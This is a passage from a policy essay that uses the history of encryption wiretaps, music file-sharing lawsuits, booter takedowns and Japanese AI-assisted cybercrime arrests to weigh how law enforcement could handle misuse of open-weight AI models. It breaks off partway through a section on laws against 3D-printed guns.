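In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the Senate that unbreakable encryption would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism if investigators had no way to recover the keys. The FBI later called this problem "going dark". American courts publish yearly figures on wiretaps in criminal cases, which make it possible to check part of his prediction.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Not deciphered | Undeciphered share of all wiretaps |
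|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 | 15 | 0.05% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |
| 2024 | about 2,280 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The Mercatus Center (2016), a free-market research centre, compiled the figures up to 2014. The 2015 encryption figures come from the courts' report as quoted in Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), and those for 2020 come from the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The last two rows combine state and federal cases from U.S. Courts and its *Wiretap Report 2025*. Prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps. Excluding them raises the final share to about 35%.

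Freeh's prediction was badly wrong for nearly 20 years. Strong encryption was free, but few people managed to use it. In a 1999 experiment, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted messages with PGP. Only a third succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Encryption became a serious obstacle to wiretaps only after large companies built it into products people already had. Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way it could not undo in 2014, and WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages in 2016.

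The early figures probably understate the problem. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reports an objection from Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, that agents don't apply for a wiretap at all when they expect a suspect to use encryption. The number of wiretaps has since fallen by 58%, which fits her explanation, although much of the latest drop came from the Drug Enforcement Administration finishing a backlog. The figures also leave out foreign-intelligence wiretaps and, more importantly, locked phones.

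The FBI told Congress that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

By 2025, investigators could not decipher 93% of the wiretaps that encountered encryption, so Freeh was largely right about those, but he was wrong that this would cripple the police. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests reported in 2025, 3% more than the year before, even though courts had authorised 24% fewer wiretaps. An encrypted app does not hide everything on a tapped line, and investigators still have informants, payment records and phone location data.

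### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to make sure it could give the authorities access to customers' online backups. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to be able to help when the authorities later obtain a warrant. A company that receives one may not reveal it, even to the US Congress, according to FIPR (2025), a British internet policy think tank. The *Washington Post* revealed the order in February.

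Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can open them for the police. With an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, only the user's devices have the keys, so Apple has nothing useful to hand over. Apple refused to weaken the feature and withdrew it from new users in Britain. That gave the Home Office much of what it wanted there, but it also denied the extra protection to every British customer who would have chosen it. A criminal who knows about the change can keep backups on a computer at home and encrypt them with free software.

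Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the judges refused in April 2025 (11KBW, *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple*, 2025). Computer Weekly reported on a later tribunal filing that set out "assumed facts" for the judges to work from. On those facts, the order covered iCloud data from users anywhere in the world, including people who had never turned on the optional feature.

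In August 2025 the American government announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that the Home Office then issued a second order. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case. The new order applies to users in Britain, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026), and Apple has challenged this order too. The campaign group Liberty (2026) said on 4 August that the tribunal had notified it of the complaint, and no ruling has been reported since.

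The main objection to such orders is that a way in for the police can also let in criminals and foreign spies. This has happened with telephone networks. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several phone companies and in some cases reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Other governments have tried to avoid the problem by having phones check files before encrypting them, which has its own dangers.

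### How far the comparison with AI goes

Encryption software and open-weight models are both files that anyone can copy, and most people use them lawfully. The investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, did not remove the program from computers that already had it. Similarly, a government that charged the publisher of a model after release would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

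Judging by the wiretap figures, convenience may also matter more than publication alone. PGP was free for more than 20 years before encryption obstructed many investigations. An open-weight model that needs expensive hardware and some skill may attract few casual offenders until somebody puts it in an easy-to-use app. This lends some support to Mark MacCarthy's plan to work through hosting and cloud companies.

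Police can also use some of the same methods on people who run AI models at home. Officers with a warrant can seize or hack a person's computer, but they need a suspect first. Investigators could reach thousands of EncroChat users at once because they all depended on one company's servers, whereas people who run models at home have no shared server.

The comparison also fails for the more basic reason that encryption hides evidence of a crime, while a model can supply the means to commit one. A drug dealer with an encrypted phone still has to buy, move and sell drugs, and the police can investigate each of those steps. A sufficiently capable model might teach people to make a nerve agent or write the software for a cyberattack, which would increase the number of people able to do serious harm. This matters most for mass-casualty attacks, which only rules that apply beforehand can prevent,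 according to Steven Shavell's analysis.

Acting early also does less harm to ordinary people with AI models than with encryption. Weakening encryption exposes everyone's bank details and private messages, so the safest policy for ordinary people was to let strong versions spread. Removing instructions for weapons from a model's training data affects most users very little. The failure of the 1990s export rules is good evidence against trying to track down copies of a model after its release, but weak evidence against testing the model and cleaning its training data beforehand.

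## The music industry's lawsuits against file sharers

The American government investigated the author of PGP and left its users alone, but the record industry pursued the people who shared copied music. Between 2003 and 2008, record companies sued, threatened or settled with at least 30,000 people for sharing songs online, according to the EFF, a digital-rights group that had opposed them in court (EFF 2008). Many Americans stopped sharing, or said they had, but millions continued.

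Most of the people the record companies pursued had used peer-to-peer programs such as Kazaa, which copy files directly between users' computers. The industry had first sued the makers of such programs. It forced Napster to close in 2001, but users quickly moved to newer programs, many of which had no central server for a court to shut down.

### From an internet address to a name

A Kazaa user who offered songs to others revealed an internet address, the number that a provider assigns to a customer's connection. Investigators for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the industry's trade body, used Kazaa to search for its members' songs and noted the addresses of people offering them. Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers* reports that the early lawsuits targeted people sharing 1,000 files or more. Someone who downloaded songs without offering any was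 fairly safe from being sued.

Only the internet provider could match an IP address to a customer. At first the RIAA used a 1998 copyright law to subpoena names without a judge's review. It had issued more than 3,000 of these subpoenas by December 2003, when a federal appeals court ruled for the provider Verizon, holding that the law didn't cover files on customers' own computers. From January 2004 the record companies instead sued unnamed "John Does" and asked a judge to let them subpoena the provider. This gave customers a chance to object, but the record companies still filed 5,460 lawsuits that year.

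In 2007 the RIAA began asking universities to forward letters that offered to let students settle for around $3,000 before any lawsuit. It sent more than 5,400 letters to 160 institutions within a year, and recipients could pay by credit card on a website.

### Settlements and two trials

Most people settled for between $3,000 and $11,000. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per song, with the top rate for deliberate copying. The copyright owner doesn't have to prove any loss. A person who had shared 1,000 songs could therefore owe at least $750,000 if the companies sued over all of them.

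Only two cases reached a jury. In 2007 a Minnesota jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a single mother, to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. The judge ordered a new trial because he had wrongly told jurors that offering the songs was infringement even if nobody had downloaded them. A second jury awarded $1.92 million and a third $1.5 million. The judge cut both awards to $54,000, but in 2012 an appeals court restored the original $222,000. Joel Tenenbaum, a student in Boston who admitted sharing 30 songs, lost $675,000 in 2009. His judge cut the award to a tenth of that, but higher courts eventually restored the full amount. Tenenbaum later filed for bankruptcy. On Shavell's analysis, awards that far beyond a person's means add little deterrence.

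### The wrongly accused

An internet address identifies an account but not the person using it. In the first round of lawsuits, the record companies sued Sarah Ward, a grandmother in Massachusetts, for sharing rap music on Kazaa, which did not run on her Macintosh. They sued Gertrude Walton of West Virginia months after she died. They sued Lee Thao of Wisconsin because his old cable modem was still registered in his name after he left the provider. An RIAA spokesperson was unapologetic, saying, "When you go fishing with a driftnet, sometimes you catch a dolphin," but the companies dropped the case against Ward.

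EFF chose these cases to discredit the campaign, and nobody knows how common such mistakes were. The number of settlements doesn't show this, because innocent people also had good reason to settle. Suppose a lawyer would charge $10,000 to defend a case that the companies would settle for $4,000. Someone certain of winning would still save $6,000 by settling, unless the court was likely to make the companies pay the legal bill.

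### What surveys and network traffic showed

The Pew Research Center asked Americans about downloading before and after the first lawsuits, in telephone surveys of roughly 1,400 internet users each.

| Survey date | Internet users who said they downloaded music |
|---|---|
| October 2002 | 32% |
| March–May 2003 | 29% |
| November–December 2003 | 14% |
| February 2004 | 18% |
| January 2005 | 22% |

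The RIAA filed its first 261 lawsuits in September 2003, and by the end of the year the share of people downloading music had halved. Pew Research Center's *14% of Internet users say they no longer download music files* reports that close to 6 million people said they had quit because of the lawsuits.

Some respondents probably lied, since the publicity had made downloading risky to admit to a stranger on the phone. But companies that monitored volunteers' computers also found a decline. comScore found 15% fewer people running Kazaa in November 2003 than a year earlier, and Nielsen measured a 41% fall in Kazaa's traffic between late June and late September. At least part of the decline was therefore real, though it may have begun before the threat of lawsuits. CNN Money (2003) reports that another panel of 40,000 people shared 852 million music files in April and 655 million in June. The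 RIAA announced its plan to sue individuals only in late June, although it had won an early round against Verizon in April.

Network measurements gave a different result. In *Is P2P dying or just hiding?*, Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues recorded an hour of traffic on a major link between San Jose and Seattle in May 2003 and another in January 2004. They searched for strings of characters typical of each file-sharing program, which let them recognise some traffic that users had disguised. File sharing took up 96.3 megabits per second in the first hour and 96.6 in the second, in both directions combined. Traffic on Kazaa's network had fallen, but traffic from BitTorrent, a newer program, had more than doubled.

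Two one-hour samples are weak evidence of a national trend, and the later one probably included more home users. The results are also compatible with Pew's, because the researchers measured the amount of data transferred rather than the number of people sharing files. A film was well over 100 times as large as a song, so if thousands of casual users stopped sharing music while a few enthusiasts moved to BitTorrent for films, the number of sharers would fall without reducing traffic.

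Pew's surveys did not ask whether downloads were authorised, so the rebound in its figures may include legal downloads. Apple's iTunes shop opened in 2003, and *Music and video downloading moves beyond P2P* (Madden and Rainie, 2005) found that the share of music downloaders using paid services rose from 17% to 34% in a year. Excluding users of paid services, about 15% of internet users downloaded music in both February 2004 and January 2005. The rebound could therefore have come entirely from people who paid for at least some of their music.

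Other people switched to methods that the industry couldn't monitor. By early 2005, 19% of music and video downloaders had copied files from someone else's iPod or other player, and 28% had received them by email or instant message. These methods made a lawsuit much less likely, but the record companies still weren't paid.

In the longer run, peer-to-peer sharing grew, with traffic doubling between September 2003 and June 2005, according to figures EFF cites from BigChampagne, a firm that record labels used. Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) reports that an EFF lawyer rejected the RIAA's claim that the lawsuits were a "strong deterrent". But the growth in sharing doesn't prove that the lawsuits failed, because fast home connections were also spreading and sharing might otherwise have grown even more. Among people with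 broadband at home, the share who downloaded music was 41% in spring 2003, 23% in early 2004 and 29% a year later. The deterrent effect seems to have partly worn off among them.

### Heavy and light sharers

Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked 2,056 Kazaa users from March 2003 to March 2004 without contacting them. This showed how many songs each person offered, which surveys cannot do. According to passages quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012), most of the heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%, and most of the lighter sharers cut theirs to about a third. After a court ruled for Verizon, which made it harder to identify people, those still on the network used it more often.

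The heavy sharers probably reacted most because the RIAA was looking for them. But the researchers drew their sample from Kazaa's 6,000 most active users, some of whom would probably have shared less even without the lawsuits. They also could not rule out that people had moved to other networks. Users could nearly remove their legal risk by no longer offering files, and still download them. Plenty of songs remained available because a small number of sharers could supply everyone else.

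### A sharer's chance of being sued

Pew's February 2004 survey implied that 23 million Americans downloaded music. If the record companies had chosen that year's 5,460 defendants from them at random, each person would have had about a 1 in 4,200 chance of being sued. With a typical settlement of $4,000, the expected cost for the year was

5,460 ÷ 23,000,000 × $4,000 ≈ $0.95

which was slightly less than the price of one song on iTunes.

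People who shared many songs faced a higher risk. An article on ido.bi cites a BigChampagne estimate that 86% of sharers offered fewer than 200 songs. If the industry sued only the other 14%, or about 3.2 million people, each of them had a 1 in 590 chance of being sued in a given year and an expected cost of about $7 a year. The jury awards against Thomas-Rasset and Tenenbaum hardly change this, because their combined $897,000 adds only about $30 per person when spread over the 30,000 people the industry pursued.

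In Becker's model, an expected penalty of $1 or even $7 a year should have deterred almost nobody, since a regular downloader saved far more than that. Yet when Pew estimated from a survey that 6 million people had quit because of the lawsuits, the RIAA had sued only 1,977, or about one for every 3,000 who quit. Few people can have known the real odds, and many news stories featured students and single parents facing ruin. A loss of $4,000 is also much more frightening to someone with no savings than the expected penalty suggests. Some people may have stopped because they learned from the coverage that sharing was illegal, rather than out of fear. The proportion of downloaders who said they cared about copyright rose from 27% to 37% in less than a year.

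It is easy to make people fear a penalty more than the real risk warrants, but hard to keep them afraid. File sharers could see that almost nobody they knew had been sued, and newspapers lost interest. The RIAA stopped publishing monthly totals in early 2006.

### Sweden's law of 2009

Sweden provides better evidence of how quickly such fear fades. From 1 April 2009, copyright owners there could ask a court to make an internet provider name the customer behind an IP address. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) compared Swedish internet traffic with traffic in Norway and Finland, where the law had not changed. The traffic measure didn't depend on people reporting their file sharing honestly, and it covered every file-sharing program, so switching programs would not have looked like quitting.

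Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% overnight. It was 22.5% lower than the comparison predicted in April to June, 14.3% lower in July to September, and only 1.5% lower in October to December, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Adermon and Liang assumed that file sharing had made up half of all traffic, which would mean that sharing fell by about 37% over the first six months.

Music sales rose at the same time. The published version, *Piracy and music sales* (2014), puts the increase at 36% over six months and the fall in traffic at 16%. CD sales then returned to normal, while digital sales stayed high.

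The law was barely enforced. Five audiobook publishers asked for a name on the first day, but appeals held up every case, and by October 2010 no provider had handed anything over. Several providers had begun deleting their records so they would have nothing to disclose. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) reports that hundreds of thousands of people took steps to get around the law. Adermon and Liang concluded that a law like this probably needs convictions to have a lasting effect.

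Two other developments make the Swedish figures harder to interpret. The founders of The Pirate Bay, the largest BitTorrent site, were on trial in Stockholm that spring, and a court convicted them on 17 April, so the new law may not have caused all of the early drop. The streaming service Spotify was also growing fast, and streaming uses data too, so total traffic could have recovered even if some people had permanently stopped sharing files illegally.

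### France's warnings

Under a 2009 French law known as Hadopi, people caught sharing files received two warnings and faced legal action only after a third offence. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues compared French iTunes sales with those in other European countries, using data from the four major record labels. They estimated that growing public awareness of the law raised sales by 22% to 25%, with larger increases for the kinds of music that people pirated most.

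Danaher and colleagues disclosed in a 2012 version that the record industry's international federation had paid Danaher to present the results to it, but said they had done the research independently. Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* instead attributed the rise in sales to more French people buying iPhones. That alone would not explain why sales rose most for heavily pirated music, unless young people both bought more iPhones and preferred that music.

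A survey of French internet users, summarised in La Quadrature du Net's *Studies on file sharing*, found no substantial deterrent effect from the country's law against file sharing. People who knew more about the law and the alternatives to file sharing tended to leave the monitored networks for other illegal sources. The law could still have persuaded casual users to buy more music while committed ones copied it elsewhere.

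### From users to internet providers

In December 2008 the RIAA said it would stop suing large numbers of individuals and work with internet providers instead. The lawsuits had brought years of hostile press, and EFF reports that a Sony executive called them a "money pit". A provider could send thousands of warnings for much less than the cost of a lawsuit. Five large American providers agreed to a system of up to six warnings, with penalties such as slower connections for people who ignored them. The system ran from 2013 to 2017.

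The industry also kept suing the companies behind file-sharing programs. LimeWire, then one of the most popular, shut down its service in October 2010 after losing in court. CDRinfo reports that 9% of American internet users were getting music from peer-to-peer services at the end of that year, compared with 16% three years earlier. The figures don't show how much of the fall came from closing LimeWire, since legal music was also becoming cheaper and easier to find.

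Record companies then tried to make providers pay for their customers' copying. Sony and others sued Cox, an American internet provider, after sending it more than 163,000 infringement notices. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the companies accused Cox of keeping repeat offenders connected to collect their subscription fees, while cutting off customers who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

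On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. The majority held that a provider is liable for contributing to customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that the copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged the copying or sold "a service tailored to infringement". Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result, but Sotomayor's opinion argued for keeping broader grounds of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

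Providers now have less reason to disconnect customers over accusations untested in court, which protects people like Lee Thao. The ruling also leaves copyright owners with less leverage over providers, so some may go back to suing users. If courts applied the same test to a company that hosts AI models, it would not be liable merely for knowing that some users infringe copyright. But the ruling interprets copyright law, and Congress can still impose separate duties on hosts, as it did with intimate images in the Take It Down Act.

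### Why people who run AI models are harder to find

The RIAA could find people to sue because file sharing happens in public. A computer offering songs has to give its address to strangers, and an investigator can pose as one of them. A computer running an open-weight model doesn't need to contact anyone, so even an industry willing to bring 30,000 lawsuits couldn't collect users' addresses this way.

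People who download a model through BitTorrent are briefly as visible as Kazaa users were. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, people shared them over BitTorrent, and anyone who joined in could have recorded the others' IP addresses. Such a record was evidence of infringement when the files were songs, but for a general-purpose model it would show only that somebody on that connection had obtained a file that most people use lawfully, not what they later did with it.

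## Police action against buyers of denial-of-service attacks

Record companies frightened people who shared songs by filing lawsuits that cost thousands of dollars to settle. Police have relied more on warnings with buyers of denial-of-service attacks, who are also mostly young. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters or stressers sell these attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and the buyer needs almost no technical skill.

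Gamers use booters to disconnect their opponents, and teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams at school. Most attacks last only 5 to 10 minutes and are too weak to bring down a large website. Operators claim that booters are for testing one's own servers, and many customers wrongly believe that using them is legal. Police think most customers are minors. Booters let unskilled people commit crimes that used to require an expert, as do AI models that write malicious software, so the long record of police action against booters is a useful guide to enforcing the law against users of these models.

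### Sentences, seizures and a closed forum

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared police actions with two records of attacks. One came from decoy computers that logged the targets of a kind of attack booters commonly sell. The other was the running total of attacks that many booters display to impress customers. Operators could have inflated these totals, but attack numbers in both records fell sharply at the same times, so the totals were probably roughly accurate.

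Police had not left some booters alone as a comparison group, so the researchers used a method called an interrupted time series. They fitted a growth trend and a seasonal pattern to weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below what the model predicted. In simplified form, the model is

log(expected attacks) = constant + 0.010 × week + season + event

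The trend term of 0.010 means that attacks were growing by about 1% a week. For the FBI's operation against booters in December 2018, the event term was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were roughly 32% lower than the trend and season predicted. This was one of five periods in which attacks were notably lower than predicted.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
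| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers picked these periods because attacks had dropped, then matched them to events in the news, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but did not change significantly in Russia, which rarely extradites suspects. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

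The length of a sentence seems to have mattered little. The largest fall followed the sentencing of one of Mirai's creators, whose software was behind some of the biggest attacks until then. He received six months of home confinement rather than prison, and had to pay $8.6 million. Other events were disrupting the market at about the same time, so the sentence may not have caused the whole fall. In April 2017 a British court gave a 24-month sentence to a 19-year-old whose booter had reportedly carried out 1.7 million attacks for customers, and there was no measurable drop. That fits Daniel Nagin's conclusion about severity, though there were too few cases to test it properly.

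Closing a single booter had only a brief effect, even when it was the largest. Webstresser had 151,000 registered users, according to Verdict, but the market recovered within weeks of its seizure. The effect lasted longer when customers had trouble finding any seller. HackForums, a big English-language hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent, and attacks stayed down for 13 weeks. During that period, in December 2016, police in several countries also arrested 34 suspected booter users and interviewed and cautioned 101. The study cannot separate the effect of the forum closure from that of the police action.

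The HackForums closure gives a rough idea of what might happen if Hugging Face removed a model that criminals favoured. Attacks were still for sale elsewhere, but casual buyers had to look harder. The effect on AI misuse would probably be smaller, because closing a booter, unlike removing a model, also cuts off its existing users.

### The British search advertisements

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements aimed at young people. When somebody in Britain searched for booters, an advertisement warned them that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

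Attacks on British targets stopped growing while the campaign ran. Collier and colleagues indexed the number of attacks on British and American targets to 100 in June 2016 and compared their trend lines. In 2017 the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on British targets stayed flat until August 2018, then jumped and began growing again.

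This is good evidence, but it comes from a single campaign. The data show the locations of victims rather than attackers, so the comparison works only if British buyers mostly attack British targets, which is plausible for people trying to win online games. Police later ran similar advertisements in other European countries, with mixed short-term results.

Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly kept new people from starting, and had less effect on those already buying attacks. They doubt that buyers weighed the risk of punishment as Gary Becker's model assumes. Booter users told one another that the attacks did little harm and were practically legal, so a newcomer who believed them had no reason to fear punishment. An advertisement could correct these beliefs just before a first purchase.

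News of an operator's long prison sentence is much less likely to reach that newcomer. A 15-year-old who wants to win a game probably doesn't read court reports, and may not see what the sentence has to do with a $10 subscription. But new teenagers become interested in these attacks every year, so police have to keep paying for the warnings.

### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

In a much larger operation on 14 December 2022, police in several countries seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. They seized 13 more in May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results with four sets of attack data and a log of everyone who tried to visit the seized sites. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose which booters to seize.

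The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. This may overstate the effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation. The second wave had no clear effect.

Just over half of the booters seized in the first wave came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. Most reappeared at an address very similar to their old one, but the new sites from the first wave drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals. Attacks still recovered, perhaps because new booters opened or the remaining customers moved to other services. A quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives. The two largest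 booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

The NCA also set up fake booters before the first wave. People who tried to register saw a warning that they had reached a police site, and officers visited a few of them at home. The fake sites attracted 7,001 visits in two months, mostly within about a week. The NCA revealed the operation in March 2023, which gave customers a reason to distrust every new booter. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on HackForums than in earlier years, and much less talk of booters being legal.

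Fake sites are more intrusive than advertisements because they collect details of people who may have been curious and never attacked anyone. They also raise questions about entrapment. But the customers were easy to identify, since only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or VPN, and none through the anonymity network Tor.

### Letters, visits and arrests

The seizures were part of Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign that has run since at least 2018. Its officers have increasingly pursued customers as well as operators, but they rarely arrest the customers. British police had already pursued customers in 2015, after somebody leaked the customer database of a booter called LizardStresser. They arrested six people who had bought attacks, and visited about 50 others who had registered. Registering was not a crime, so the officers explained the law and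 warned them to stop. After the Webstresser seizure, British police planned to visit or warn 250 more people.

The latest big round, in April 2026, was far larger. Police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, seized 53 web addresses, obtained 25 search warrants and made four arrests, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. Investigators had uncovered 3 million accounts, so the warnings covered at most a few per cent of them, though one person may hold several accounts. PC Gamer's *DDoS is not a game. It's a crime!* takes its title from the campaign's message to young people.

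A mass letter is probably weaker than an advertisement at stopping a first attack, because its recipients already have accounts. It should still worry recipients who thought they were anonymous, since it shows that the police have their address. Police have published how many warnings they sent, but that doesn't show how many recipients stopped. A better test would compare people who received a letter with similar customers who didn't. Police could do this with little extra work by choosing at random whom to write to first.

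In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a denial-of-service platform that had already lost a web address in 2022. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to security experts, the platform had more than 550,000 users and charged €25 to €19,999. Customers who paid the lowest and highest prices probably have little in common, and a warning letter is unlikely to deter someone willing to spend thousands of euros.

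The number of attacks seems to be falling, partly because of police work. But *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the remaining attacks are more intense, as attackers use hijacked cloud servers and very large networks of infected machines. This would fit with casual buyers leaving and committed attackers staying, though better equipment could also explain it. *Taking Down Booters* (Vu et al., Light Blue Touchpaper) says that turning booters from a toy for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals "alone would be a win".

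### Japanese arrests over AI-assisted attacks

Japan has brought several cases against people accused of using AI to commit computer crimes. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no background in IT, for creating ransomware with the help of free online chatbots. Police had reportedly found the program on his computer after an earlier arrest over a fraudulently obtained SIM card. He had apparently not used it on anyone, but making such a program is itself a crime in Japan. A court gave him a three-year sentence, suspended for four years.

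The later suspects were younger and did more damage. In February 2025 police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who had allegedly used ChatGPT to improve a program for fraudulently opening Rakuten Mobile phone contracts. In July 2026 they arrested a 15-year-old over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026) reports that he admitted cancelling 46,812 accounts in less than four hours and said he held no grudge against the company.

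The boy, who had started learning programming at primary school, had found the weakness in Bandai's system himself, and ChatGPT wrote the program that exploited it. The company noticed the damage and blocked him, but he got back in about 30 times. The company reported the attack, and police identified him from communication records.

The same month, Tokyo police arrested an 18-year-old over a January 2025 attack on the app of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. He was 16 at the time of the attack, which compromised the data of 7.24 million users, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026). Police allege that he worked with accomplices. In December 2025, they had arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over the same attack. The company itself had discovered the intrusion.

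All of these suspects used hosted models, yet the investigations into the Bandai attack and Hayashi's ransomware did not start with a report from the AI provider. Police could probably have traced the Bandai attack in the same way if the boy had run an open-weight model at home, because the evidence was in the victim's records. The provider's logs could still have helped to prove what he intended. Private image-making often leaves no evidence in a victim's records.

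A well-known piece of malicious software built around an open-weight model was a research experiment, not a crime. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware, which it named PromptLock, that relied on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had made it. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Security companies can therefore sometimes find such a program without records from an AI provider, but only once a copy leaves its maker's computer.

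### Warning people who use local models

Police could adapt the search advertisements to AI quite easily. They could warn people who search for a model that will write ransomware, or ask download sites to display a notice beside models altered for hacking. The warning would have to be about the crime, since downloading and running a model is lawful. An innocent researcher would lose only a few seconds, and the police would not need to know who had seen the warning.

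Letters would be much harder to adapt to AI users. Police could write to 75,000 booter customers because investigators had obtained the booters' account records. Somebody who runs a model at home has no account, but a website that sells access to a criminal chatbot does have customers, and investigators could obtain its records in the same way. Police would also have to explain different things to different people, since a beginner may not realise that trying out a program on someone else's website is a crime, but Hayashi surely knew that ransomware is illegal.

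### Criminal records for minors

The gentler measures matter more because so many offenders are children. One 17-year-old in the LizardStresser investigation received 12 months in a young offenders' institution and had to pay his victim more than £1,000. A conviction like that can close off jobs in computing, where the same skills would be useful. Warnings are cheap and, as Collier and colleagues point out, keep young people out of the criminal justice system, which can make them more likely to reoffend.

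In 2010 Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 controlled studies that compared taking young offenders to court with releasing them or sending them to a diversion scheme. Court did not reduce later offending on average and appeared to increase it slightly. Few of these young people had committed computer crimes, so the result may not fully apply to young people who buy denial-of-service attacks.

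Britain's Cyber Choices programme tries to steer young people towards legal work in computer security. The Dutch scheme Hack_Right gives young first offenders training and a mentor in the industry, instead of a sentence or as part of one. A formal caution is harsher than a letter or a home visit, because the police record it and the young person has to admit the offence.

Diversion is harder to justify after an attack like the one on Bandai, which had to suspend its service and later said that up to 1,366,000 items of personal information might have leaked. The boy had continued after the company blocked him, and police had arrested him the month before for allegedly getting into another person's account. An arrest still need not lead to prison, because Japan normally sends suspects under 20 to a family court. The court can put them on probation or send them to a juvenile training school,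 and it refers only the more serious cases back to prosecutors.

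## Laws against making guns on 3D printers

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design. Most owners print things like toys, spare parts and prototypes, but since 2013 people have also printed working guns. A gun design, like a model's weights, is a file that anyone can copy. American governments first tried to keep these files off the internet, and later focused on people who make, sell or possess untraceable guns. The number of such guns fell most clearly after new rules for companies selling kits of gun parts, which buyers finished at home without a printer.

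### From the State Department's order to the states' lawsuits

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by the law student Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them was an unlicensed export of weapons data. The government had once had a similar suspicion about the release of PGP, an encryption program. Defense Distributed complied, but users had already put copies on file-sharing sites.

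Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and lost the early rulings, but the Trump administration settled in mid-2018, agreeing to let the company publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the settlement, and others joined them. A federal judge in Seattle blocked it on 31 July, the day before the company's planned relaunch. For the next few months the company mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead.

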